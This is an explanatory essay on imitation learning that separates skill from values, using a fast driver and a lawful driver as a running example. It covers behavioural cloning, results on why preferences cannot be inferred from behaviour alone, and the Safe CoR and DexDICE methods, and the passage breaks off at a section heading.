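# Learning skill from some demonstrators and values from others

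## Two kinds of teacher and what a learner can take from each

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to act from records of others acting. Robots learn this way from human operators, and language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text that people wrote. A *demonstrator* is any person or system whose recorded behaviour or text is used for training. The demonstrators who perform a task best do not always behave the way designers want the system to behave, so designers may want it to learn skill from some demonstrators and standards of conduct from others.

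A fast driver crosses a city in twenty minutes, handles the car superbly and jumps red lights when the junction looks clear. A lawful driver stops at every red light and takes forty minutes, partly because waiting takes time and partly because of timid braking, poor routes and long hesitation at roundabouts. An engineer has recordings of both and wants a car that drives as well as the fast driver and as lawfully as the lawful one. Some of the twenty-minute gap comes from the lawful driver's lack of skill, but the rest comes from obeying the law, and no method can eliminate that part.

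### How a machine copies a driver

In the standard description of such a problem, a *state* $s$ is the situation at a given moment, including the road, the lights and the car's speed. An *action* $a$ is what the driver does in that state, and a *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Two numbers score the driver's behaviour. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ measures success at the task, and the *cost* $c(s,a)$ measures the violation of a norm and is zero for lawful behaviour. An engineer who could write down both would look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays under some limit $\delta$.

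Usually nobody can write them down. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward. It studies this pairing of a fast demonstrator with a safe one, on a real robot and in simulation, with a learner that sees only recordings.

The simplest way to use recordings is *behavioural cloning*, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Given a dataset $D$ of state-action pairs, training adjusts the policy to minimise

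$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

The loss is small when the policy assigns high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. For continuous actions such as speed, the usual alternative is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, as given in *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a work on robots that move among pedestrians. Neither formula has a term for whether the action was clever or lawful. The method assumes that the expert acts optimally, as the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states, but neither driver does.

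Another weakness of cloning, which matters for small datasets, is that errors tend to compound. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is likely to be worse. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road. According to the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025), the policy may make up actions in states that the demonstrations never covered.

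*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts cloning with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward whose best policy would reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. The learner can then pursue that reward on roads the demonstrator never drove. The fast driver's record fits a person who cares nothing for red lights, but it also fits one who cares and fails to notice them. A theorem about splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward shows that behaviour alone cannot settle which explanation is true.

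### Copying one driver, or both

If the engineer clones only the lawful driver, the car also learns that driver's timid braking and poor routes. Seo and colleagues measured a similar loss on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. One operator steered it by joystick and recorded ten fast, possibly unsafe runs, ten slow, careful ones, and 94 others. A policy cloned from the careful runs alone took 36.0 seconds on the trials in which it reached the goal, while the four other methods took between 15.8 and 16.9. It still spent 3.81% of its time too close to an obstacle and reached the goal in only eight of ten trials, presumably because ten runs leave many situations uncovered. The gap in speed is large, though the test covered only one robot in one arena, with ten trials per method.

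Cloning only the fast driver fails in the opposite way. Seo and colleagues cloned high-performing demonstrations on nine tasks in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. This method had the highest average reward of the ten they compared, but its average cost was 1.68 times the permitted limit, and it stayed within the limit on only one of the nine tasks.

Pooling the recordings is, in a sense, a compromise. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that when several experts label the same situations equally often, a learner trained on them with the cloning loss and unlimited data learns the plain average of their action probabilities. If the fast driver jumps a clear red light 80% of the time and the lawful driver never does, the pooled policy jumps it 40% of the time. Its expected reward is also the average of the two, so it can never beat the better expert. Under the squared loss,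 speeds average as well. If one driver does 70 km/h in a 50 zone and the other does 40, the car does 55, which is slower than the fast driver and still illegal.

Low-temperature sampling changes this arithmetic by making a trained model choose its most probable action almost every time. Zhang and colleagues show that this amounts to a majority vote among the experts. In the example, the car would now almost always stop, since stopping has 60% of the probability. But if the fast driver had supplied three quarters of the recordings, jumping the light would have 60%, and the car would almost always jump it, because the vote favours whichever behaviour is most common in the data. Seo and colleagues reject pooling for a related reason, that it leaves the learner to separate safety from performance within one mixed dataset.

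A learner can make better use of the lawful driver's recordings by inferring limits from them than by copying their style. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) infers from safe demonstrations which behaviour is permissible, then lets a learner pursue a new goal within those limits. In its driving experiments, constraints learned from defensive drivers carried over to aggressive driving, while plain imitation of the same drivers failed. Dual-expert learning, the setting of *DexDICE*, takes the goal from recordings too. The learner copies the fast driver as closely as it can while staying within the lawful driver's *support*, the set of situation-action pairs that the lawful driver visits with nonzero probability.

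### What counts as skill and what counts as values

*Skill* here means the ability to reach a given goal, as measured by task performance, such as travel time across the city, the share of trials that end at the destination, or the number of problems solved. A *norm* is a rule of conduct that the designers want the learner to follow even when breaking it would help with the task.

*Values* are what a learner pursues and what it refuses to do. We measure them by the learner's choices when norms conflict with other goals. A car that meets only green lights commits no violations, whatever it learned from the fast driver. To find out whether it keeps the norm, we have to test it at a red light on an empty road with a passenger who is late. A low count of violations is therefore weak evidence about values unless the test includes situations where breaking a norm would serve another goal.

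A *trusted set* is a small body of examples or documents whose values the designers endorse, whatever level of skill they show. The lawful driver's recordings are one. *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar setup in robotics, in which the learner gets a small clean set of demonstrations and a large noisy one. But "clean" there means well performed, so a clumsy but scrupulous demonstrator would belong in the noisy set.

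The word "safe" also needs care, since in the robotics literature it usually means that the cost stays within a limit. In the benchmark that Seo and colleagues use, a method is safe on a task if its average cost is at or below the limit, and going well below it earns no extra credit. A car allowed a small number of violations could commit them all at red lights and still pass. Obeying a cost limit is much narrower than having good values, because the cost covers only the violations that somebody chose to score and does not distinguish a car that stops because of the light from one that stops because of the traffic. Results on cost are still useful because they show whether a learner can pick up one specific restriction from one source and its competence from another.

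### Language models as imitators of a crowd

The same mathematics describes how language models learn. A model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Let the state be the text so far and the action be the next token. The training objective, in the notation of the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right],$$

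where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$. Apart from the sign and the names this is the cloning loss, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) sets out the equivalence formally.

A language model's demonstrators are whoever wrote its training text. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a language model learns to mimic a group of people with differing capacities and biases, rather than a single person. A corpus taken from the web holds patient explanations by good teachers, confident nonsense, and fraudulent emails by skilled fraudsters. Some demonstrators are no longer human. The pretraining corpus described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

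Having many demonstrators can help a learner acquire skill. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games between players rated below a cap. With low-temperature sampling, the models capped at 1000 and at 1300 both played at around 1500. This sampling acts like a majority vote among the players, which removes their blunders because these differ from player to player. Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with invented facts. Each of their simulated experts knew only a fifth of the facts and had the rest wrong, yet a model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of queries correctly.

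This depends on the errors being independent. Errors of conduct often aren't, because people break a norm for the same reason, that they benefit from it, and a majority vote keeps a violation that most of the crowd shares. Abreu and colleagues also analyse crowds of specialists, in which a model can outperform two sources $a$ and $b$ only if, on average, the source that is better on a topic also writes more about it. This is plausible for competence, since lawyers comment on law more than other people do, but less plausible for conduct, since the most prolific writers on how to break into computers may well include people who do it.

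Developers do not stop at the crowd. Training runs through several stages, each of which starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

*Pretraining* is next-token prediction on the huge mixed corpus. *Midtraining* uses the same objective on a smaller, more selective mixture. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term had no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final training, typically with more code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to predict good responses to instructions, so it is again cloning demonstrators, but now chosen ones. *Reinforcement learning* has no demonstrator. The model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Some developers add *preference tuning*,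 in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a full sequence of this kind, with preference tuning between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The order can vary. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning in five separate domains, then a merger of the five resulting models, and then supervised fine-tuning.

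The stages differ enormously in size. The figures for SmolLM3, a small open model, and for Olmo 3 come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens, with long-context training | Tokens after that | Final share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | 0.3% |
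| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion | 0.7% |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 15.1 trillion | about 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (supervised fine-tuning only) | 1.9% |

The later stages resemble a trusted set in that they are small, they come last, and the developers choose what goes in. The likeness is only partial, because developers choose most of the data for skill. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes midtraining as a way to strengthen mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts. K2-Horizon's largest model underwent reinforcement learning in five domains: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention. Only the last comes close to a question of conduct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* calls the reinforcement learning stage crucial for aligning a model with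 human values, but also credits it with better mathematics and tool use. So the part of the later data that carries endorsed values is even smaller than the last column suggests.

### Where a separation can come from

A learner that sees one undivided stream of behaviour has little basis for deciding which features to keep. It needs a marker from outside the behaviour to identify them, and there are three main places to put one.

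*Labels on the demonstrators* are the most direct way to tell the two kinds of teacher apart. The engineer sorts the recordings into "fast" and "lawful", and the algorithm treats the two groups differently. Weaker labels identify only who produced each recording, such as which player played which chess game. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) uses such labels to estimate how expert each person is in each kind of situation. However, its method measures expertise as closeness to a single best policy and does not score norms separately. Web text rarely comes with even this much information about its authors' conduct.

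*The order of the training stages* is an easier mark to use for language models, which are already trained in stages. The car would learn first from thousands of hours of the fast driver and then from a few hours of the lawful one, in the hope that the later training changes its behaviour at red lights but not its cornering. The cloning loss doesn't guarantee this. The lawful driver's hours also contain the timid braking, and a learner that copies them faithfully will pick it up.

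*Interventions during training* leave the fast driver's recordings unchanged but change what the model learns from them. An engineer might attach a removable component to the model, let it learn the habit of running red lights while the rest of the model learns to drive, and remove it after training. The engineer has to know beforehand which habit to block.

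## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what belongs to skill and what to values

An engineer who wants the fast driver's handling but not their attitude to red lights has to decide which parts of the recordings show handling and which show attitude. More recordings would not settle this, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the question stays open even for an observer who knows what the driver would do in every possible situation.

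### A person as a planner and a reward

Their model splits a person into two parts. The reward $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state and stands for everything the person cares about, norms included. (The reward in the earlier driving formulas scored only the task, with a separate cost for violations.) The *planner* $p$ turns a reward into a policy. It holds whatever lies between wanting and doing, such as intelligence, habits, false beliefs and blind spots. The person then behaves according to

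$$\pi = p(R),$$

and an observer sees only $\pi$. Roughly, $R$ is the person's values, and $p$ is the person's skill together with its defects.

**Theorem 1.** For every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$ there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

*Proof.* Let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. It starts to restrict the reward only once the planner is fixed or at least narrowed down.

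Inverse reinforcement learning already had two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the order of preference also stays the same. Watching a person in too few settings leaves several reward functions possible, but watching them in more settings resolves this. More observation cannot resolve the ambiguity in Theorem 1, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows the complete policy.

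### Six readings of one driver

Suppose jumping a red light saves time worth 1 unit to the fast driver, and the chance of a crash differs from junction to junction. The driver jumps the light whenever this chance is below 4% and stops otherwise.

The driver may judge risks correctly and count a crash as a loss of 25, since 4% of 25 is 1. Or the driver may count a crash as a loss of 500 and underestimate every risk by a factor of twenty. A 4% risk then looks like 0.2%, and 0.2% of 500 is also 1. Both explanations predict the same choice at every junction, although the driver is hurried and judges risk well in the first, but is cautious and judges it badly in the second.

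The same behaviour also fits an explanation in which both the planner and the reward are reversed. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$. For example, a driver who hates saving time, wants to crash and always picks the worst way to get what they want will behave exactly like the hurried driver.

Armstrong and Mindermann add three degenerate pairs, which fit any behaviour whatever:

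- $(p_\pi, 0)$, an indifferent planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$, a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the greedy pair's reward reversed.

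The choice between readings matters once a machine with better judgement than the driver acts on the inferred reward. The last column of this table shows what the machine would do at a red light where the true risk is 2%.

| Reading of the driver | Planner | Reward | Machine's choice at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, good judgement | Best action, true risks | 1 for time saved, −25 for a crash | Goes |
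| Cautious, bad judgement | Best action, risks divided by 20 | 1 for time saved, −500 for a crash | Stops |
| Sign-reversed | Worst action, true risks | −1 for time saved, 25 for a crash | Stops, and goes where the driver stopped |
| Indifferent | The driver's policy, whatever the reward | 0 | No preference |
| Greedy | Highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does | Goes |
| Anti-greedy | Lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does | Stops |

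The greedy reading amounts to behavioural cloning, since it treats everything the driver does as wanted.

A machine cannot protect itself by choosing a policy that is tolerable under every reading. Let $V_R^\pi$ be the total reward that $\pi$ can expect under $R$, and let the *regret* be the shortfall from the best possible policy, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^* - V_R^\pi$. From earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann take the bound

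$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi', R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

So for any policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward. This is again because reversing the sign of the reward reverses the sign of the policy's return. The regrets of $\pi$ under $R$ and $-R$ therefore add up to the gap between the best and the worst policy for $R$, so at least one of them must be half of that gap or more.

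### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach on planner-reward pairs, measuring a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A short instruction, "apply $p$ to $R$", produces the policy from any compatible pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are close to that minimum because each can be built from $\pi$ with a few extra lines of code. A reasonable pair and its sign-reversed version differ by only two minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

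These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Someone could design a language that gives the true pair a one-character name, but they would need to know the true pair first. Measuring complexity by running time as well as program length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures that use one of those pairs in some states and another elsewhere.

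Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair a sensible judge would pick is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the strength of each human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. American and Indian observers also gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so a decomposition contains information about the person who made it.

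This is the weakest step. Behaviour presumably does come from wants and thinking of some kind, so the true pair could be very long and still be the shortest program that generates the person's behaviour. If so, the degenerate pairs, which are built on top of the behaviour, would be slightly longer, and a strict preference for simplicity would reject them. But the sign-reversed twin would still differ from the true pair by only a few characters.

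### What a trusted set adds

People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone, and compare this limit to David Hume's argument that statements of fact cannot establish what ought to be.

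A trusted set supplies one such assumption. By including the lawful driver's recordings in it, the designers assume that this driver's values are good, which the recordings could never establish. This assumption does not specify what those values are. Theorem 1 applies to the lawful driver too. Stopping at red lights is consistent with respect for the law, but also with a nervous habit of braking at anything bright.

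To infer trusted people's values from their behaviour, the designers must also assume that these people act competently on what they value. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a trusted set that admits people of any skill. If the learner treats the lawful driver as competent at everything, it has to conclude that the driver wanted the journey to take forty minutes, and a car pursuing the inferred reward would hesitate at roundabouts on purpose. If it treats the driver as generally incompetent, it could interpret stopping at red lights as another mistake.

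We can avoid both errors by assuming only that the lawful driver recognises a red light and can stop for it, even if they do everything else badly. This is plausible because stopping is easy, but such an assumption is much less safe when following a norm takes expertise. Inverse constraint learning, which infers rules from the behaviour of people who follow them, also depends on an assumption about how those people pursue their goals.

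If we also assume that both drivers would rather arrive sooner, the fast driver's recordings can help to interpret the lawful driver's. The faster journey shows what was possible, so the lawful driver's hesitation at roundabouts counts as a lack of skill. But waiting at red lights would count as a lack of skill too, unless the designers specify that these stops reflect the driver's values, so they have to identify the norm at least roughly before the learner can find it.

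Evidence from inside the demonstrator could replace some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, someone reading her code could see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to know that the variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables.

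### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 allows any function as a planner, including ones that no person could plausibly have. It covers the case where nothing is assumed, and most replies add a modest assumption and examine how much more can then be inferred from behaviour.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped found inverse reinforcement learning, answered the theorem in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019). He grants that the chess champion Garry Kasparov could logically have wanted to lose every game and played the best moves only because his way of deciding was perfectly reversed. But Russell argues that it makes no sense to say someone prefers a goal if they never take an obvious route to it. He proposes assuming *minimal rationality*, which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Interpreting harder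 choices requires a model of human limits, because an observer who assumed perfect rationality would conclude that Lee Sedol wanted to lose when the program AlphaGo beat him at Go.

Minimal rationality is itself a normative assumption, so this reply accepts the theorem and fills the gap it exposes. Russell calls the difference a matter of emphasis. His assumption rules out the sign-reversed driver, who would have to swerve away from an easy chance to crash. It does not distinguish the hurried driver from the cautious one with bad judgement, because both stop when a lorry is plainly about to cross. A dashboard that displayed the true risk could distinguish them. If both drivers believed the display, the hurried driver would keep going up to a risk of 4%, while the cautious driver would begin to stop at 0.2%.

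The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He grants the observer unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open. He points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to mimic that person perfectly. To surpass the person, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes, which determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Ordinary machine learning cannot produce this error model by improving its predictions, because predictions are just as accurate when mistakes and intentions are not separated. Christiano does expect simple error models to work in narrow domains, such as driving from one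 place to another, so the red-light case is easier than running a company or designing a city.

#### Learning how a demonstrator plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could infer from data how a demonstrator plans. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar tasks, and that the designers know the reward on some of them. Their demonstrators were simulated agents in small grid worlds: an optimal one, five with a systematic bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. The learner received 7,000 policies with their rewards and trained a neural network to plan as the demonstrator did. It then used the network to infer the rewards behind 1,000 further policies.

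A machine that planned perfectly with the inferred rewards earned an average of 89.5% of the maximum reward. Assuming instead that the demonstrators were optimal reduced this to 67.0%, and assuming that they were *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better actions with higher probability, reduced it to 79.7%.

Their other method used no known rewards. It started with a network trained to plan optimally, adjusted it to fit the demonstrators, and earned 86.4%. Without that start it earned 2.6%, as one would expect of a learner with no way to tell a reward from its negative. Nearly all of the method's performance therefore depended on a very general assumption, that demonstrators are close to optimal.

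Planning with a neural network lowered performance on the five biased agents without noise. The learned planner earned between 81.0% and 91.8%, while an exact planning algorithm that wrongly assumed near-optimal behaviour earned between 87.5% and 98.9%. But on the noisy overconfident agent, the exact algorithm fell to 8.7%, against 79.2% for the learned planner. A wrong assumption can therefore do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on the kind of error the demonstrator makes. These results come from simulated agents whose true rewards the experimenters knew, which is never the case with real people.

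An engineer could try the same with the fast driver, by paying the driver for fast laps on a closed track and learning how they plan when the goal is known. But the track has no red lights, and the engineer may learn little about how well the driver judges cross traffic from how well they judge bends. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the planner stays the same across tasks, because people probably have different biases on different tasks.

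#### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Some biases make it easier to infer rewards from behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of where the larger reward is, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the choice. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer can then infer which reward is larger, but only if they know the person is over-optimistic.

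Researchers can try to reduce errors in the model of the demonstrator by making it more detailed or learning it from data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how much of the error they have to remove. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the standard models of behaviour, including optimality and Boltzmann rationality, and finds that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. A companion paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), gives exact conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the inference fails.

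A nearly correct assumption about the lawful driver's competence does not guarantee a nearly correct account of the driver's values, so it is safer to use the trusted set to learn a few conspicuous norms than to infer a complete reward from it.

### Learning what a person wants without adopting it

The car need not adopt the fast driver's values, even if it infers them correctly. In his 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell gives the example of a passport official who takes bribes to pay for their children's schooling. A robot can understand this motive without becoming corrupt, and may help to get the children to school in some other way. Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should treat behaviour as evidence of those preferences. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes a passage from Russell's book explaining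 that the machine would learn a separate predictive model of each person's preferences, rather than have a single set of values installed.

With this approach, the car can record that the fast driver cares little about red lights, but it still stops at them because cyclists and pedestrians have preferences too. It can still learn from the fast driver's recordings how to corner and which routes are quick.

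Behavioural cloning does not make this distinction, because the function it trains to predict the driver's next action also drives the car. When that function predicts a violation, the car commits one. A machine of Russell's kind needs at least two parts, one that models people and another that decides what to do about them.

Russell's distinction also doesn't solve the inference problem, because the machine still has to work out what each person wants. He proposes keeping the machine uncertain, so that it has a reason to ask. Suppose the car considers the driver equally likely to be hurried or cautious at the junction with a 2% risk. Going is worth 0.5 if the driver is hurried (1 minus 2% of 25) and −9 if the driver is cautious (1 minus 2% of 500), an average of −4.25. Stopping is worth 0. Asking first, and going only if the driver has understood the risk and agrees, is worth 0.25 on average,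 so the car does best to ask. But the answer is also behaviour. A driver who underestimates risks may sincerely say "go", so the car needs some assumption about the driver's judgement to determine how much the answer reveals.

A harder problem is deciding whose preferences count and how much. A machine that adds up everyone's preferences needs a weight for each, including those of people who enjoy harming others. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell has a "gut feeling" that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. He told Gardels that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief that requires killing them, which limits how much weight such beliefs can have. Most people would agree, but the limit is a moral judgement that no record of the believer's behaviour contains. The designers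 would have to supply it separately, perhaps through a trusted set that shows how to weigh one person's wishes against another's safety.

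## Copying a skilled demonstrator within limits set by a safe one

Dual-expert imitation learning is the most direct mathematical version of the engineer's problem. The designers label one set of recordings as skilled and another as safe, so the learner does not have to infer anyone's reward from behaviour. It still needs a rule for determining from the safe recordings what it is allowed to do.

### A bonus for resembling the skilled driver

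Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Safe CoR*, built an early method on distances. Their learner practises by trial and error in a simulator. At each state $s$ it computes $\Delta_{\text{skill}}$, the root-mean-square distance from $s$ to the states in the skilled recordings, and $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$, the same distance for the safe recordings. These determine a *constraint reward*

$$\mathrm{CoR}(s) = \frac{g(\Delta_{\text{skill}})}{g(\Delta_{\text{skill}}) + g(\Delta_{\text{safe}})}, \qquad g(\Delta) = \left(1 + \tfrac{\Delta}{3}\right)^{-2}.$$

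The value is 0.5 when the learner is equally far from both demonstrators, and about 0.61 when its distance is 1 from the skilled one and 2 from the safe one. The learner adds a tenth of this value to its reward and a hundredth to its cost. Resembling the skilled demonstrator therefore raises the learner's reward, but it also uses up part of the permitted cost.

Information about which of the fast driver's habits break a rule has to come from ordinary reward and cost signals, not from the bonus, so the designers must already have defined those signals.

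Kwon and colleagues added the bonus to several existing algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, it reduced OffTRC's violations from 23.3 to 8.9 per episode and raised its reward from 850 to 882. On the Jackal, a real wheeled robot, it nearly doubled the reward of another algorithm, CPO, and reduced its cost from 36.2 to 12.6, under the limit of 25.

But reward fell in other cases. On a simulated task of reaching a goal around hazards, CPO's reward dropped from 21.6 to 19.1 and OffTRC's from 16.1 to 14.9. Both algorithms also lost reward in the Jackal simulator, where their costs were already well within the limit before the change, so the task did not require the added safety. A third algorithm, SDAC, lost a little reward in MetaDrive and reached its destination in 2% of episodes instead of 17%.

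### Staying where the safe driver has been

Seo and colleagues remove the need for reward and cost signals. Their algorithm, DexDICE, works with the *stationary distribution* of a policy, which is the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Let $d_{\text{skill}}$ and $d_{\text{safe}}$ be the distributions of the two demonstrators. The learner solves

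$$\min_\pi \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_{\text{skill}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{supp}(d_\pi) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(d_{\text{safe}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d') = \sum d \log (d/d')$ is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The constraint keeps the policy within the safe demonstrator's support, which includes even their rarest choices.

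For example, a skilled driver and a safe driver each choose between the same three roads. The skilled driver takes an illegal shortcut on 60% of trips, a short legal road on 35% and a long road on 5%. The safe driver never takes the shortcut, and takes the short legal road on 10% of trips and the long road on 90%.

With one step, the best policy is the skilled driver's distribution with the forbidden option removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 100%. The short legal road gets $0.35/(0.35+0.05) = 87.5\%$.

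The main alternative is *distribution matching*, which keeps the policy close to both drivers by minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{skill}}) + \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{safe}})$. With equal weights ($\alpha = 1$), each road's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of the two drivers' probabilities for it. This product rule gives $\sqrt{0.35\times 0.10} = 0.187$ for the short legal road and $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.90} = 0.212$ for the long one, so the short road gets about 47% of the probability.

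| | Illegal shortcut | Short legal road | Long road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled driver | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Safe driver | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Pooling both drivers equally | 30% | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| Matching both drivers equally | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Support constraint | 0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Matching also avoids the shortcut here, because the divergence from the safe driver would be infinite if the policy ever took it. But matching copies the safe driver's preference for the long road, which no norm requires. The support constraint depends only on whether the safe driver ever does something, not how often.

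### From recordings to a policy

The exact distributions $d_{\text{skill}}$ and $d_{\text{safe}}$ are unknown. The learner has a few recordings of each demonstrator and a larger unlabelled collection, with distribution $d_{\text{all}}$, that includes both sets. The unlabelled recordings show how actions change the state and provide a common reference for comparing the two demonstrators.

Estimating a probability distribution over many continuous variables is hard, but estimating the ratio of two distributions is easier because it reduces to classification. DexDICE trains two classifiers, or *discriminators*. One learns to distinguish skilled recordings from unlabelled ones, and the other does the same for safe recordings. A perfect discriminator for the safe set would output $C = d_{\text{safe}}/(d_{\text{safe}}+d_{\text{all}})$, so the ratio follows from its output:

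$$r_{\text{safe}} = \frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{d_{\text{all}}} = \frac{C}{1-C}.$$

The skilled ratio $r_{\text{skill}}$ comes from the other discriminator in the same way.

Ideally, the learner would compare safe behaviour with unsafe behaviour, but it has no recordings marked as unsafe. Seo and colleagues treat the unlabelled collection as a mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour in unknown proportions. Whatever the proportions are, the ratio of safe to unlabelled behaviour ranks state-action pairs in the same order as the ratio of safe to unsafe behaviour would. The ranking doesn't give the cut-off between safe and unsafe pairs.

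The designers choose a fraction $\kappa$ of the safe behaviour that they are willing to reject, and set the threshold at the $\kappa$-quantile of $r_{\text{safe}}$ over the safe recordings. The learner accepts every pair whose $r_{\text{safe}}$ is at or above the threshold.

Suppose the unlabelled trips use the shortcut 40% of the time, the short legal road 25% and the long road 35%. The safe ratios are 0 for the shortcut, $0.10/0.25 = 0.4$ for the short road and $0.90/0.35 \approx 2.6$ for the long one. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the threshold is 0.4 and the short road passes. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the threshold rises to 2.6, and the learner discards the short road along with the shortcut. A cautious setting therefore removes the rare efficient choices that make the safe recordings useful.

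#### Multipliers and weighted cloning

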